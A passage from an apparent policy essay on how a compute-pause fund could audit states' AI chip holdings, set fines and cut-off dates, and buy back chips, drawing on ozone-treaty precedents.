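Checking every country every year is expensive, so the fund verified only a fifth of its small users annually. If it drew a fresh sample each time, a country had about a 49 per cent chance of being audited within three years. If audits always found fraud, a fine slightly larger than the gain would be enough to deter it. A pause fund could sample states with a few hundred chips in the same way. It could also copy the technical audits that the committee ordered before it considered paying HCFC producers. The auditors recorded each plant's designed capacity and how much of it the plant had used, and were told to find out whether CDM credits had encouraged the plant to produce more.

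Heavy fines create a risk for honest states, because chips fail in every data centre. A government that faced a fine of 16 times the payment for each dead chip might not join. The fund could let states correct their lists without penalty until inspectors chose a site, and fine them only when failures were well above the usual rate.

### A combination of rules

The precedents support starting with a past cut-off date, which the likely donors could announce now. The treaty should make new chips subject to the pause without paying for them, and stop states from adding more once they sign. For old chips, the fund could pay storage costs and a fixed sum based on what each state had in use on the cut-off date. It would pay in arrears after random tests and keep part of the money until the end. It would buy chips with no permitted use and destroy them, paying less than the price of a second-hand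 replacement. Under these rules, the state in the example would lose $625 million by adding the 20,000 extra chips, and would also lose money by falsely claiming to have them.

The least certain part is whether anyone would believe the date would hold. Governments have moved such dates before, and the pressure to do so would be greatest when an important state refused to join. A state could also still threaten to restart any chips it kept. Holding back money makes that threat more expensive to carry out, but a government that thought it could win an AI race might not care about losing $1.3 billion.

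These rules would also make the fund less attractive to the states that donors most need to persuade. A state with 5,000 chips and plans for 50,000 would receive little for its chips, and would have to accept inspectors and the risk of fines. Donors could offer it a larger sum based on its population, which would not reward construction. But they would be paying it mostly for signing, and other states with few chips would expect the same. If donors found that too expensive, they would have to either move the date, which would lead every other state to expect a reward for building, or leave the state outside the pause, which would let anyone install new chips there.
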